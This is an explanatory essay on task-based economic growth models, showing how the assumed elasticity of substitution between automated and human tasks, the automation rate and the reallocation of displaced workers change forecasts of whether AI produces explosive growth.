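# How Assumed Substitution Between Tasks Changes Forecasts of AI-Driven Growth

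## How models turn task automation into growth

Economic growth is the yearly rise in an economy's output of goods and services. In the United States, it has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change that rate vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over a decade, while others think world output could grow by more than 30% a year (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). At 30% a year, output would multiply almost fourteenfold in a decade. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they would already call that massive.

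Much of this debate uses one family of models, which treat production as a long list of tasks that people or machines can do. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how well plentiful output from automated tasks can make up for scarce output from the rest, and about how fast machines take over more tasks.

### Output made from tasks

A task is a unit of work that production needs, such as tilling soil or checking an invoice. The method can change (a spade, an ox, a tractor steered by satellite) while the task stays the same. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, line the tasks up from 0 to 1, write $X_i$ for the amount of task $i$ that gets done, and combine them with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

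$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

$Y$ is output and $A$ is general productivity. The task elasticity σ measures how easily producers can substitute one task for another. If the price of one task rises by 1% relative to another's, producers use about σ percent less of it relative to the other. The substitution parameter ρ expresses the same elasticity on a different scale, where a σ of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of −1 and a σ of 0.3 to a ρ of −2.33.

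Suppose a restaurant has two tasks, cooking and table service. Each has half the weight in the formula and starts at one unit, so output is also one. Cooking then becomes a hundred times as productive, while table service stays the same.

| σ | ρ | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.3 |

When σ is 0, every dish needs a fixed amount of service, so extra food sits in the kitchen. When σ is between 0 and 1, better food can partly make up for slow service, but output still has a ceiling because someone has to bring the food to the table. Economists call tasks with σ below 1 complements, and service here is the bottleneck, or weak link. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling. Each doubling of cooking raises output by the same proportion, however far cooking outstrips service, though the restaurant would still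 produce nothing with no service at all. Above 1, it can produce output without any service. At σ = 2, for example, the owner could dismiss the waiters, sell food through a hatch and still produce 25 units.

The other half of the model says who does what. Aghion and his co-authors let one unit of labour produce one unit of any task that machines have not taken over, and one unit of capital produce one unit of any task that they have. Let β be the automated share of tasks, $K$ the stock of capital and $L$ the labour force. Spread evenly, capital supplies $K/\beta$ to each automated task and labour supplies $L/(1-\beta)$ to each of the others, so that

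$$Y = A\left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Joseph Zeira began this line of work in 1998 with a model in which σ equals 1. Long-run growth in output per worker is then $g/(1-\beta)$, where $g$ is the growth of general productivity and $\beta$ is the automated share of tasks. With $g$ at 1%, raising the automated share from a third to a half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2%. The model implies that two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income, but neither changed much for most of the twentieth century. To address this, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo assumed that new tasks for people are created while machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead kept the list of tasks fixed and set σ below 1.

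### More automated tasks or better machines

AI can raise β by taking over tasks that people do now. It can also do already automated tasks better or at lower cost, which works like a larger $K$ in the formula. When σ is below 1, these two changes can have very different effects.

With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, one unit of labour, ten units of capital and half of the tasks automated, output is 3.64. Doubling the productivity of the machines raises output to 3.81, a gain of about 5%. Raising the automated share from 50% to 60% instead gives 5.10, a gain of 40%. Machines were already plentiful on the automated tasks, so making them more productive added little. Automating more tasks put machines to work where labour was scarce and let workers concentrate on the tasks that remained. The ranking reverses if the economy starts with two units of capital, in which case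 doubling machine productivity adds 20% and raising the automated share adds only 10%.

The historical record seems closer to the ten-unit case. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) asked what would have happened to US private business if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never moved on to new tasks. Total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in capital and labour cannot account for, rose by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. With σ set at 0.3, they estimate that at least 87% of that growth would not have happened.

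Their account of why is a little surprising. If firms switch a task from labour to capital at exactly the moment when the two cost the same, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now belongs to machines, which improve quickly, and no longer to people, who improve slowly. (The jump in the worked example arises because machines there were already far cheaper than the labour they replaced.)

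The 87% figure may be unreliable because it depends on an AI tool's estimates of past automation. To measure the automated share over seven decades, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each sector's tasks and judge the extent to which machines did them in each period. If the true pace of automation was half of what the tool reported, their lower bound on how much faster machines improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and their argument loses most of its support.

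### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower sectors rises. Farming is the standard example. The task model produces this "cost disease" whenever σ is below 1. If automated work becomes 10% cheaper and σ is 0.5, buyers use only about 5% more of it relative to everything else, so they spend less on it and more on the work that has not become cheaper.

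This affects growth because an improvement in a task raises output roughly in proportion to that task's cost share, its fraction of total spending. In the ten-unit economy above, machines account for 9% of spending. Doubling their productivity cuts that share to just under 5%, so a second doubling adds only 2.4% to output, half as much as the first. As the automated tasks improve, further progress on them adds less to output, and growth ends up depending on what Aghion and colleagues call "essential and yet hard to improve".

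Computers show this pattern. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but, as Jones points out, nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti tracked the share of US private business income that goes to computing equipment. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing. The fall is consistent with a σ below 1. The earlier rise is also consistent with the model, because computers can gain income share even as their price collapses if they take on new tasks fast enough.

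Better machines reduce the share of spending that goes to automated tasks, while automating more tasks increases it. In one simulation, Aghion and colleagues let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year (this fraction is the automation rate, x) and allowed no other technical progress. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income levels off near a third. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, even though they do a shrinking share of the tasks. This outcome requires x to stay moderate relative to the investment rate. If x is high enough, capital's share goes to 100%, and the economy starts to behave as forecasters of very fast growth envision.

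Moll and Imas use the Baumol effect to test forecasts of AI-driven growth. Double-digit growth requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI makes cheap, and the two doubt that people will, because so many goods depend on messy jobs, human contact or scarce physical inputs.

### Labour that investment can buy

The Baumol effect depends on the tasks that people still do. Arguments for very fast growth start from the premise that AI leaves people few or no tasks.

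An economy can quickly turn output into new factories but not into new workers, so capital grows faster than the labour force and each extra machine adds less output than the one before. AI that does a worker's job removes this constraint, since a firm can buy more of it. Output pays for chips and robots, which expand the workforce and raise output, and part of the increase pays for more chips and robots. Potlogea and Ho identify this feedback as the driver of explosive growth across a range of standard models. It is also central to Epoch AI's own model, *GATE* (2025), where the CES formula combines only labour tasks and investment supplies "digital workers" for the automated ones.

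Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider the simple case of perfect substitution, $Y = AK + BL$, where $A$ is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Once capital is very large relative to labour, output grows at about the saving rate times $A$, minus depreciation. If people save 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, growth is 15% when $A$ is 1 and 35% when $A$ is 2. When $A$ is 0.4, roughly the ratio of output to capital in today's economy, growth is only 3%. Fast growth therefore requires machines that can replace workers and are cheap relative to what they produce.

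Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, used a textbook production function in which labour has a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3, counted AI systems as labour, and let investment buy both AI systems and capital. They put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and an estimate that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. In their model, growth then passes 30% a year once the economy saves a fifth of its output, which Western countries have often done. The weak point is the brain estimate. At $10^{16}$ operations a second, an AI worker costs ten times as much, and the economy would have to save all its output to reach the same growth rate. By their figures, hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years, enough to offset the higher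 estimate.

Land and minerals do not accumulate, however capable AI becomes. Trammell and Korinek assume that such fixed inputs receive 5% of income and that the elasticity of substitution between them and all other inputs is 1. Under full automation, steady growth is then twenty times the rate of technical progress, so 1% progress would support 20% growth. If the elasticity were below 1, making natural resources complements to other inputs, they would eventually halt growth, though Trammell and Korinek do not expect such a hard limit to take effect in the foreseeable future.

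Automating research adds a second feedback loop. Research produces ideas, and an idea, unlike a machine, can be used everywhere at once. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from earlier measurements that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. If AI can do both production and research, doubling all physical inputs doubles output directly, and the doubled research effort then raises productivity by about a quarter, so output ends up about 2.5 times as large. Because output grows more than inputs, each round leaves more to reinvest per unit of input, and growth speeds up.

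Automating research alone is less reliable. Aghion and colleagues work through a case in which machines do all the research while goods still need human labour, and new ideas arrive according to

$$\dot{A} = K A^{\varphi}$$

If φ is above zero, meaning that past discoveries make new ones easier, income becomes infinite in finite time. But the 0.32 figure corresponds to a φ of about −2, the value Jones and Tonetti use, if doubling research effort doubles research output. With that value and a constant population, the same equations show growth fading instead. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production robustly speeds up growth, whereas automating research alone may not.

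### Two meanings of explosive growth

Forecasters usually define explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. Erdil and Besiroglu define it more precisely: world output in a given year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes rebounds from disasters.

Theorists often mean something stronger. Aghion and colleagues use "Type I" for growth rates that rise without bound but stay finite at every date, and "Type II" for output that becomes infinite in finite time. Type II describes an acceleration so strong that the model stops being usable at some date, though nobody expects literally infinite output.

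Steady growth of 35% a year exceeds the forecasters' threshold of 30%, but it isn't explosive in either of the theorists' senses, because the growth rate never rises and output never becomes infinite. Growth that rises without bound must eventually pass 30% a year, though this can take decades. In one set of simulations, Jones and Tonetti let machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Unless some essential tasks are never automated, income becomes infinite before 2060, yet growth is still only about 6% in 2030 and just under 10% in 2040.

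## Output when part of the work is automated

In the restaurant example, making cooking a hundred times as productive raised output from 1 to 1.98 when the task elasticity (σ) was 0.5. Making it a million times as productive would bring output to just under 2, and no further gain in cooking productivity could raise it above 2. The height of such a ceiling depends on σ and on the automated share of tasks (β). It also depends on what the cooks do once they are no longer needed in the kitchen, which the restaurant example left out.

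### Deriving the ceiling

Take an economy in which people do everything. All tasks matter equally and the labour force $L$ spreads evenly over them, so each task gets $L$ units of work and output starts at $Y_0 = AL$. Now let AI do a share β of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and an unlimited amount raised to a negative power is zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the CES formula. With $X$ units of work on each remaining task, output becomes

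$$Y = A\left[(1-\beta)X^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = A\,X\,(1-\beta)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

If the displaced workers find nothing else to do, $X$ is still $L$, and output relative to its starting level is

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = (1-\beta)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

If they all move to the remaining tasks, and are as good at them as the people already there, $X$ rises to $L/(1-\beta)$ and the result is

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = (1-\beta)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

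Erdil and Besiroglu derive this version, in which all workers move. Aghion and colleagues derive the same expression in a different way. In their model, automation concentrates a given labour force on fewer tasks, which has the same effect on output as making every worker more productive.

The table gives the highest output the economy can reach, as a multiple of where it started.

| Automated share (β) | Displaced workers | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.8 |
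|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | idle | 1.35 | 2 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 50% | all move | 2.7 | 4 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 90% | idle | 2.7 | 10 | 32 | 10,000 |
| 90% | all move | 27 | 100 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 99% | idle | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 million |
| 99% | all move | 720 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

Suppose two economists disagree about whether σ is 0.5 or 0.6. If AI automates a tenth of tasks, their ceilings on output differ by only 5%. The gap grows to about 40% when half of tasks are automated, a factor of three at 90%, and a factor of ten at 99%. In both formulas, σ sets the power to which $1/(1-\beta)$ is raised. When β is small, $1/(1-\beta)$ is close to 1, so changing the power has little effect. An economy with a tenth of its tasks automated still gets most of its output from the tasks AI hasn't automated. With 99% automated, output depends almost entirely on how far an abundance of the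 automated tasks can make up for a shortage of the remaining 1%.

A change in σ also matters more when σ is closer to 1. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds about 0.24 to the exponent, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 5.

### Where the displaced workers go

Moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks multiplies output by $1/(1-\beta)$, whatever σ is, because the automated tasks are no longer scarce and output rises in proportion to the labour on the others. With 90% of tasks automated (β = 0.9), each remaining task has ten times as many workers, and output is ten times as high as it would be if the displaced workers were idle. To get the same gain by changing only σ, we would have to raise it from 0.3 to 0.59, or from 0.5 to 0.67. Those changes are as large as many of the disagreements about σ.

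A low σ blocks massive increases in output only if many tasks stay with people or many displaced workers stay idle. Erdil and Besiroglu write that only a ρ below about −2 (a σ below a third) would block such increases, but they also assume that every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks. Under that assumption, with 90% of tasks automated, output would still rise 32-fold at a ρ of −2 and tenfold at a σ of zero.

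Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which machines do 95% of tasks in unlimited quantity and people do the rest, such as running a kindergarten or caring for a patient with dementia. They put the gain in output at $20^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, which is 3.6-fold at their σ of 0.3. This formula applies when displaced workers stay idle. If people had originally done every task and the displaced workers moved into the remaining ones, the gain would be 72-fold.

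It is hard to know how many displaced workers would move to the remaining tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes obstacles to moving. Displaced office and professional workers must search for jobs in other occupations, and a software engineer may struggle to become an electrician. In the paper's most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But even if only half of the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks when β is 90%, output is 5.5 times what it would be if none did.

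AI can also speed workers up without replacing them, and then fewer of them need to move to other work. Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5. At that value, about half of the labour that AI saves on such a task goes back into doing more of it, because the task becomes cheaper and buyers want more. The rest becomes available for other work.

### Starting from what the work costs today

It is hard to observe what fraction of an economy's tasks AI has taken over. Spending is easier to measure, so Jones and Tonetti restate the ceiling in terms of $s$, the current cost share of the tasks that AI takes over. In the CES formula, the cost share of any group of tasks equals its weight times the ratio of its output to total output, raised to the power ρ. Making one group free removes its term from the formula and leaves only the other tasks, which had a cost share of $1-s$. Output then rises to

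$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

This is the formula for idle workers with $s$ in place of β, and the two are equal in the all-labour economy above.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If AI made all of it infinitely productive, GDP would rise by 0.9% at a σ of 0.3, about 2% at 0.5 and 6% at 0.75. In a talk in May 2026, Jones said that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. This rule is a good approximation for small shares at a σ of 0.5, but it overstates the gain at 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer.

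Jones and Tonetti's larger example is cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive tasks, so $s$ is a third. Infinite productivity on those tasks would raise GDP by 19% if σ is 0.3 (they report 18%), 50% if it is 0.5 and 238% if it is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti hold the output of every other task at today's level, so no displaced office worker retrains and nobody builds more machines for the rest of the economy. This hardly matters when only software is automated, because so little labour and capital is involved, but it matters a lot when the automated work accounts for a third of GDP. Relaxing the assumptions one at a time shows the difference. In the first case, the displaced cognitive workers move to the remaining human tasks and double the labour there, while the stock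 of capital stays fixed. In the second, capital also grows in proportion to output, as it eventually does in standard growth models with a constant saving rate.

| What else changes | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Displaced workers move | 48% | 100% | 368% |
| They move and capital keeps pace with output | 169% | 300% | 1,500% |

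The bottom row matches the earlier table for an economy in which AI automates half of all tasks and all workers move to the rest (2.7 times initial output at a σ of 0.3, and 4 times at 0.5). Once capital keeps pace, only the human tasks limit output, and AI has automated half of them. So 19% is a reasonable estimate of what infinitely productive cognitive work would add before anyone had time to adjust. It is probably a poor guide to the same economy two decades later, even if σ is 0.3.

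### Plentiful but not free

AI needs chips and electricity, so the amount of work it can do is limited. In the next table, β stays at 90% and all displaced workers can move, while the increase in the amount of each automated task done, compared with the start, varies.

| Increase in automated work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
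| 100 times | 26 | 53 | 74 | 79 | 87 |
| 1,000 times | 27 | 92 | 457 | 631 | 828 |
| 1 million times | 27 | 100 | 19,000 | 316,000 | 811,000 |
| Unlimited | 27 | 100 | 100,000 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

At a σ of 0.3, a hundredfold increase brings the economy almost to its ceiling. At 0.8, the ceiling is so high that even a millionfold increase brings output only a fifth of the way there. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that assuming infinite output on automated tasks overstates the gains when ρ is close to zero. They point out that if AI never contributed more than nine times the present input on any task, output could rise at most tenfold even under full automation. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force.

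At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears. Making even one task infinitely productive would make output infinite, which Jones and Tonetti treat as a reason to find a σ below 1 natural. The argument seems weaker to the extent that it relies on infinity. If software kept a 2% cost share at σ = 1, making it a million times as productive would raise output by about 32%. That is much more than the 2% gain at a σ of 0.5, but it isn't absurd for a millionfold improvement. Output in the table doesn't jump suddenly at σ = 1 either. With a thousandfold increase in automated work, it is 457 times its initial level at a σ of 0.8 and 631 times at 1.

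When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is above 1, output depends more on the amount of AI work than on the amount of human work left over. Spending shifts towards the automated tasks as they get cheaper, the reverse of the Baumol effect, and moving displaced workers to the remaining tasks adds little. Epoch AI modelled what would happen if AI could do all remote work, using a σ of 0.5 and a σ of 10. It classed 34% of US job tasks as remote and assumed that digital workers would multiply the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced people would move to other tasks. In its model, US GDP roughly doubles at a σ of 0.5 and rises more than tenfold at a σ of 10.

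The number of digital workers matters far more when σ is 10 than when it is 0.5. With the same figures in the CES formula, raising the multiple from 100 to 1,000 takes output from about 31 to about 300 times its initial level when σ is 10, but only from 1.89 to 1.90 times when σ is 0.5. A forecaster who thinks σ is 10 therefore needs a good estimate of how many chips the world will build. That estimate matters little if σ is 0.5 and AI workers are already plentiful.

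### Fast growth below a ceiling

A ceiling on output does not limit how quickly the economy can reach it. Economists call a one-off rise in output a level effect and a lasting rise in the growth rate a growth effect. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a large enough level effect could produce explosive growth for a while. In their example, with a σ of 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, output rises a hundredfold. If that took ten years, growth would average 58% a year, and if it took twenty, it would average 26%. At a steady 30% a year, output would take more than 17 years to reach the ceiling.

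With a σ of 0.3 and idle workers, the same automation raises output only 2.7-fold. At 30% growth a year, output would reach that level in less than four years. Spread over a decade, the gain would mean growth of about 10% a year, far above anything in the modern US record but well short of explosive growth.

The ceiling formulas leave out how long the gains take to arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they could arrive too slowly for growth ever to become explosive. Even a hundredfold rise in output, spread over fifty years, averages just under 10% a year.

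Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. With a σ of 0.5 and only cognitive work exposed to AI, US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, but GDP is then only 32% higher than it would have been without AI. If automation stopped at some fixed share of tasks, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the work left to them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about 0.5% a year.

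## When the elasticity decides whether growth explodes

Machines gradually take over more tasks, so a growth forecast needs to specify how the automated share (β) changes over time as well as its level. With β rising, a forecaster has to ask whether and when growth will explode, and how fast the economy will grow in the meantime. The task elasticity (σ) can determine whether growth ever explodes but still make little difference to growth over the next fifty years.

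### Growth from steady automation

When machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, growth settles at a steady rate, as Aghion and colleagues found in their simulation. That rate follows from the ceiling formula for an economy whose displaced workers all move to other tasks. Output there is proportional to $(1-\beta)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$, so if $1-\beta$ shrinks by x a year, output grows at

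$$g = \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

If x is 1%, growth is 1.4% a year when σ is 0.3, 2% when σ is 0.5 and 5% when σ is 0.8. A higher σ makes growth faster, but the growth rate stays constant over time as long as σ is below 1.

If capital doesn't keep up, growth will depend on how fast the economy can build machines. In an economy that saves 20% of its output, loses 5% of its machines to wear each year and gets one unit of output a year from each machine, long-run growth cannot exceed 15%. At a σ of 0.5, raising x beyond 7.5% would therefore add nothing to long-run growth.

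Research behaves in much the same way. Suppose people make all the goods, while machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. Ideas then grow at

$$g_A = \frac{x/(1-\sigma) + n}{1-\varphi}$$

where n is growth in the number of researchers and φ measures how far past discoveries help or hinder new ones. With a φ of 0.5, an x of 1% and a constant number of researchers, growth is 2.9% a year at a σ of 0.3 and 4% at 0.5. Without automation it would fade to zero. (The formula requires researchers to remain the scarce input, which Aghion and colleagues show is the case when φ is above zero.)

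### What an explosion requires

As long as people keep some fixed fraction of tasks and σ is below 1, growth cannot explode. If machines take over all goods production, output becomes proportional to capital and grows at

$$g_Y = g + \bar{s}A - \delta$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of productivity $A$, $\bar{s}$ is the saving rate and δ is depreciation. Because $A$ keeps rising, so does the growth rate, without limit.

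That can still take a long time. Suppose $A$ starts at 0.4, roughly today's ratio of output to capital, with the same 20% saving rate and 5% depreciation. If productivity rises by 1% a year, growth starts at 4% and passes 30% only after about 145 years. If productivity rises by 3% a year, growth passes 30% after about 46 years. Both times would be shorter if machines were cheaper relative to what they produce.

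At a σ of exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. Let $\beta_Y$ be the automated share of goods tasks, $\beta_R$ the automated share of research tasks, and η the percentage by which 1% more ideas raises output. Aghion and colleagues' condition for income to become infinite in finite time is

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{1-\beta_Y}\cdot\frac{\beta_R}{1-\varphi} > 1$$

The first fraction measures how strongly ideas raise capital, and the second how strongly capital raises ideas. If their product is above 1, each round of feedback between the two is larger than the last. When the two automated shares and φ are all one half, growth explodes if η is above one half. With Jones and Tonetti's φ of −2 and an η of 1, machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both goods production and research for growth to explode. Philip Trammell found an error in the original proof, but the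 condition itself was right. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) gives a correct proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced.

If σ is above 1, growth in Aghion and colleagues' research model explodes under fairly general conditions, even if machines never take over another task. Enough machines can make up for any shortage of researchers, so ordinary investment is enough to make growth explode. Aghion and colleagues see this as one reason to think that σ is below 1.

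### Three endings for automation

When σ is below 1, the outcome depends on what happens to the hardest tasks. Jones and Tonetti rank tasks by how productive machines are at them relative to people, and consider three possibilities for the hardest ones.

In one case, machines can never do some of the tasks, perhaps 5%. Capital's share of income then falls to zero, and growth slows to the pace of human improvement, whatever the elasticity σ is.

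At the opposite extreme, machines are at least somewhat productive at every task. Wages rise until capital is cheaper than labor at every task, so people stop contributing to production at some finite date and capital's share of income reaches 100%. Since the machines also keep improving, growth explodes whatever σ is, unless there is an essential task at which machines can hardly improve. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers, whose speed has risen by a factor of about $10^{11}$ since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency is limited by the laws of thermodynamics. If σ is below 1, power plants matter more for growth than computers do.

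Between these extremes, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Machines are useless at the last task and nearly useless at the ones just before it, so people always have some tasks left to do. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, capital's share of income settles at about 36%. This is the case in which the exact value of σ decides whether growth explodes.

We can't tell from the historical record which ending to expect. Jones and Tonetti can choose their ranking of tasks to match data on automation and income shares since 1950, but all three endings fit those data. In their simulation based on the US business sector, the growth paths remain indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

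### How strong the feedback is

In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The number Φ measures the strength of this loop. If total output rises by 1% and research spending rises with it, output per person eventually rises by a further Φ%.

Suppose the population grows at a rate n. The larger workforce raises total output and therefore research, which adds Φn to growth in output per person. That growth pays for more research and adds Φ²n, and so on. When Φ is below 1, the sum of all these rounds is

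$$g_y = \Phi n + \Phi^2 n + \Phi^3 n + \dots = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the one before, so the sum has no limit and growth explodes. If Φ is exactly 1, a constant population would allow steady growth, while a growing population would push the growth rate up without bound.

When the human share shrinks towards zero, Φ depends on the research process, on how much ideas improve people and machines, and on capital's share of income, $s$:

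$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}\left(\theta_\ell + \frac{s}{1-s}\,\theta_k\right)$$

In the business-sector calibration, 1% more research spending eventually yields a third of a percent more ideas ($\lambda/(1-\varphi)$). An extra 1% of ideas makes people 0.5% more productive ($\theta_\ell$) and machines 4.13% more productive ($\theta_k$). The machine gain is multiplied by $s/(1-s)$, where $s$ is capital's share of income. This reduces it to a little over half, after allowing for the extra capital that higher output pays for. Together, these values give Φ = 0.95. The task elasticity σ affects Φ through $s$. When σ is higher, machine output loses less of its value as it becomes plentiful, so capital keeps a larger share of income.

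Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that uses quantities closer to the data:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{\text{human task productivity growth} + x/(1-\sigma)}{\text{initial output growth}}$$

Their business-sector inputs are 0.5% for human productivity growth, 1.7% for x and 3% for output growth, with population growth of 1%. They work out the case of σ = 0.3. The other rows below use the same formula and inputs with different values of σ.

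| σ | Φ | Long-run growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 3.9% a year |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 7% a year |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 41% a year |
| 0.4 | 1.11 | explodes |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | explodes |

Φ passes 1 when σ reaches 0.32. The full formula, with its other parameters fixed, puts the threshold at about 0.33. Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3 is therefore just below the threshold for explosive growth in their own model, and the σ of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use is well above it.

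I would not put much weight on the long-run growth rate at 0.3, because the full calibration gives 19% a year and the approximation gives 41%. The two values of Φ differ by less than 0.03, but $1-\Phi$ is so small that this difference roughly doubles the growth rate.

The threshold also depends heavily on x, so two forecasters who agree about σ can still disagree about whether growth explodes. With the other inputs unchanged, growth explodes when x is above 2.5% × (1 − σ). If the true automation rate is half the rate Jones and Tonetti got from their AI tool, the threshold for σ rises from 0.32 to 0.66. At an x of 4%, the rate they use for an economy in which all machines improve as fast as computers have, Φ is 1.5 even when σ is zero.

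Changing σ alone is also somewhat artificial, because the model must still fit past growth. If human productivity rose by 0.5% a year, Jones and Tonetti's accounts of the business sector since 1950 imply that productivity from all other sources fell by 0.6% a year if σ is 0.3, and by 1.4% a year if σ is 0.5. The approximation leaves out this unexplained decline, so part of the explosion it predicts at higher values of σ comes from assuming that the decline has ended.

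### Why the acceleration can be so slow

Jones and Tonetti's equations also show how quickly growth changes. If capital keeps pace with output and its share of income is constant, the growth rate of output per person, $g_y$, itself changes at the proportional rate

$$\frac{\dot g_y}{g_y} = n + \frac{\Phi-1}{\Phi}\,g_y$$

When Φ is close to 1, the last term almost disappears. The feedback is strong enough to sustain the economy's current growth rate but too weak to raise it much. Nearly all of the increase comes from population growth, and with n at 1%, the growth rate can rise by only about 1% of its current value each year, for example from 2% to 2.02%. At a Φ of 0.95, growth takes about 80 years to go from 2% to 4% and more than 200 years to reach 10%, though it eventually approaches 19%.

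We apply the same equation and business-sector inputs to three economies that start at 2% growth per person and differ only in σ. After fifty years, growth is 2.5% with a σ of 0.1, 3.2% with 0.3 and 4.7% with 0.5. People living through the first few decades would find it hard to tell which economy they were in. The economy with a σ of 0.5 passes 30% growth about a century after the start, and its income becomes infinite some 13 years later.

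These are rough figures. With the faster computer-industry inputs (a Φ of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%), income becomes infinite in about 38 years under the equation, close to the roughly 40 years in Jones and Tonetti's full simulation. With business-sector inputs, growth rises more slowly in their simulation than under the equation, reaching only 2.5% by 2075. This is because, as Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth cannot accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

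The results for Φ below 1 also assume that the population grows forever. If population growth (n) fell to zero, long-run growth would be zero whether Φ were 0.5 or 0.95. With Φ above 1, growth would still explode, but later.

### Feedback through chips and software

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single process of automation drives both goods production and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides the economy into sectors, including software research, hardware research and goods production, and lets progress in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. Better algorithms and chips supply more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms and chips. Higher output also pays for more computing power and research. Growth explodes if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns,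 the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short account of the same model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, only 13% is enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate. Hardware matters most because its research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns than research elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks in the other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

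Davidson and colleagues note that their 13% threshold assumes a σ of 1, which rules out bottlenecks from the tasks that only people can do. With a lower σ and a fixed set of automated tasks, the feedback would die away, because automation would bring a one-off gain in output too small to sustain it for long. If AI does 13% of the tasks in a sector where people used to do all of them, and every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks, the ceiling formula shows that unlimited AI labour raises the sector's output by at most 32% at a σ of 0.5 and 22% at 0.3.

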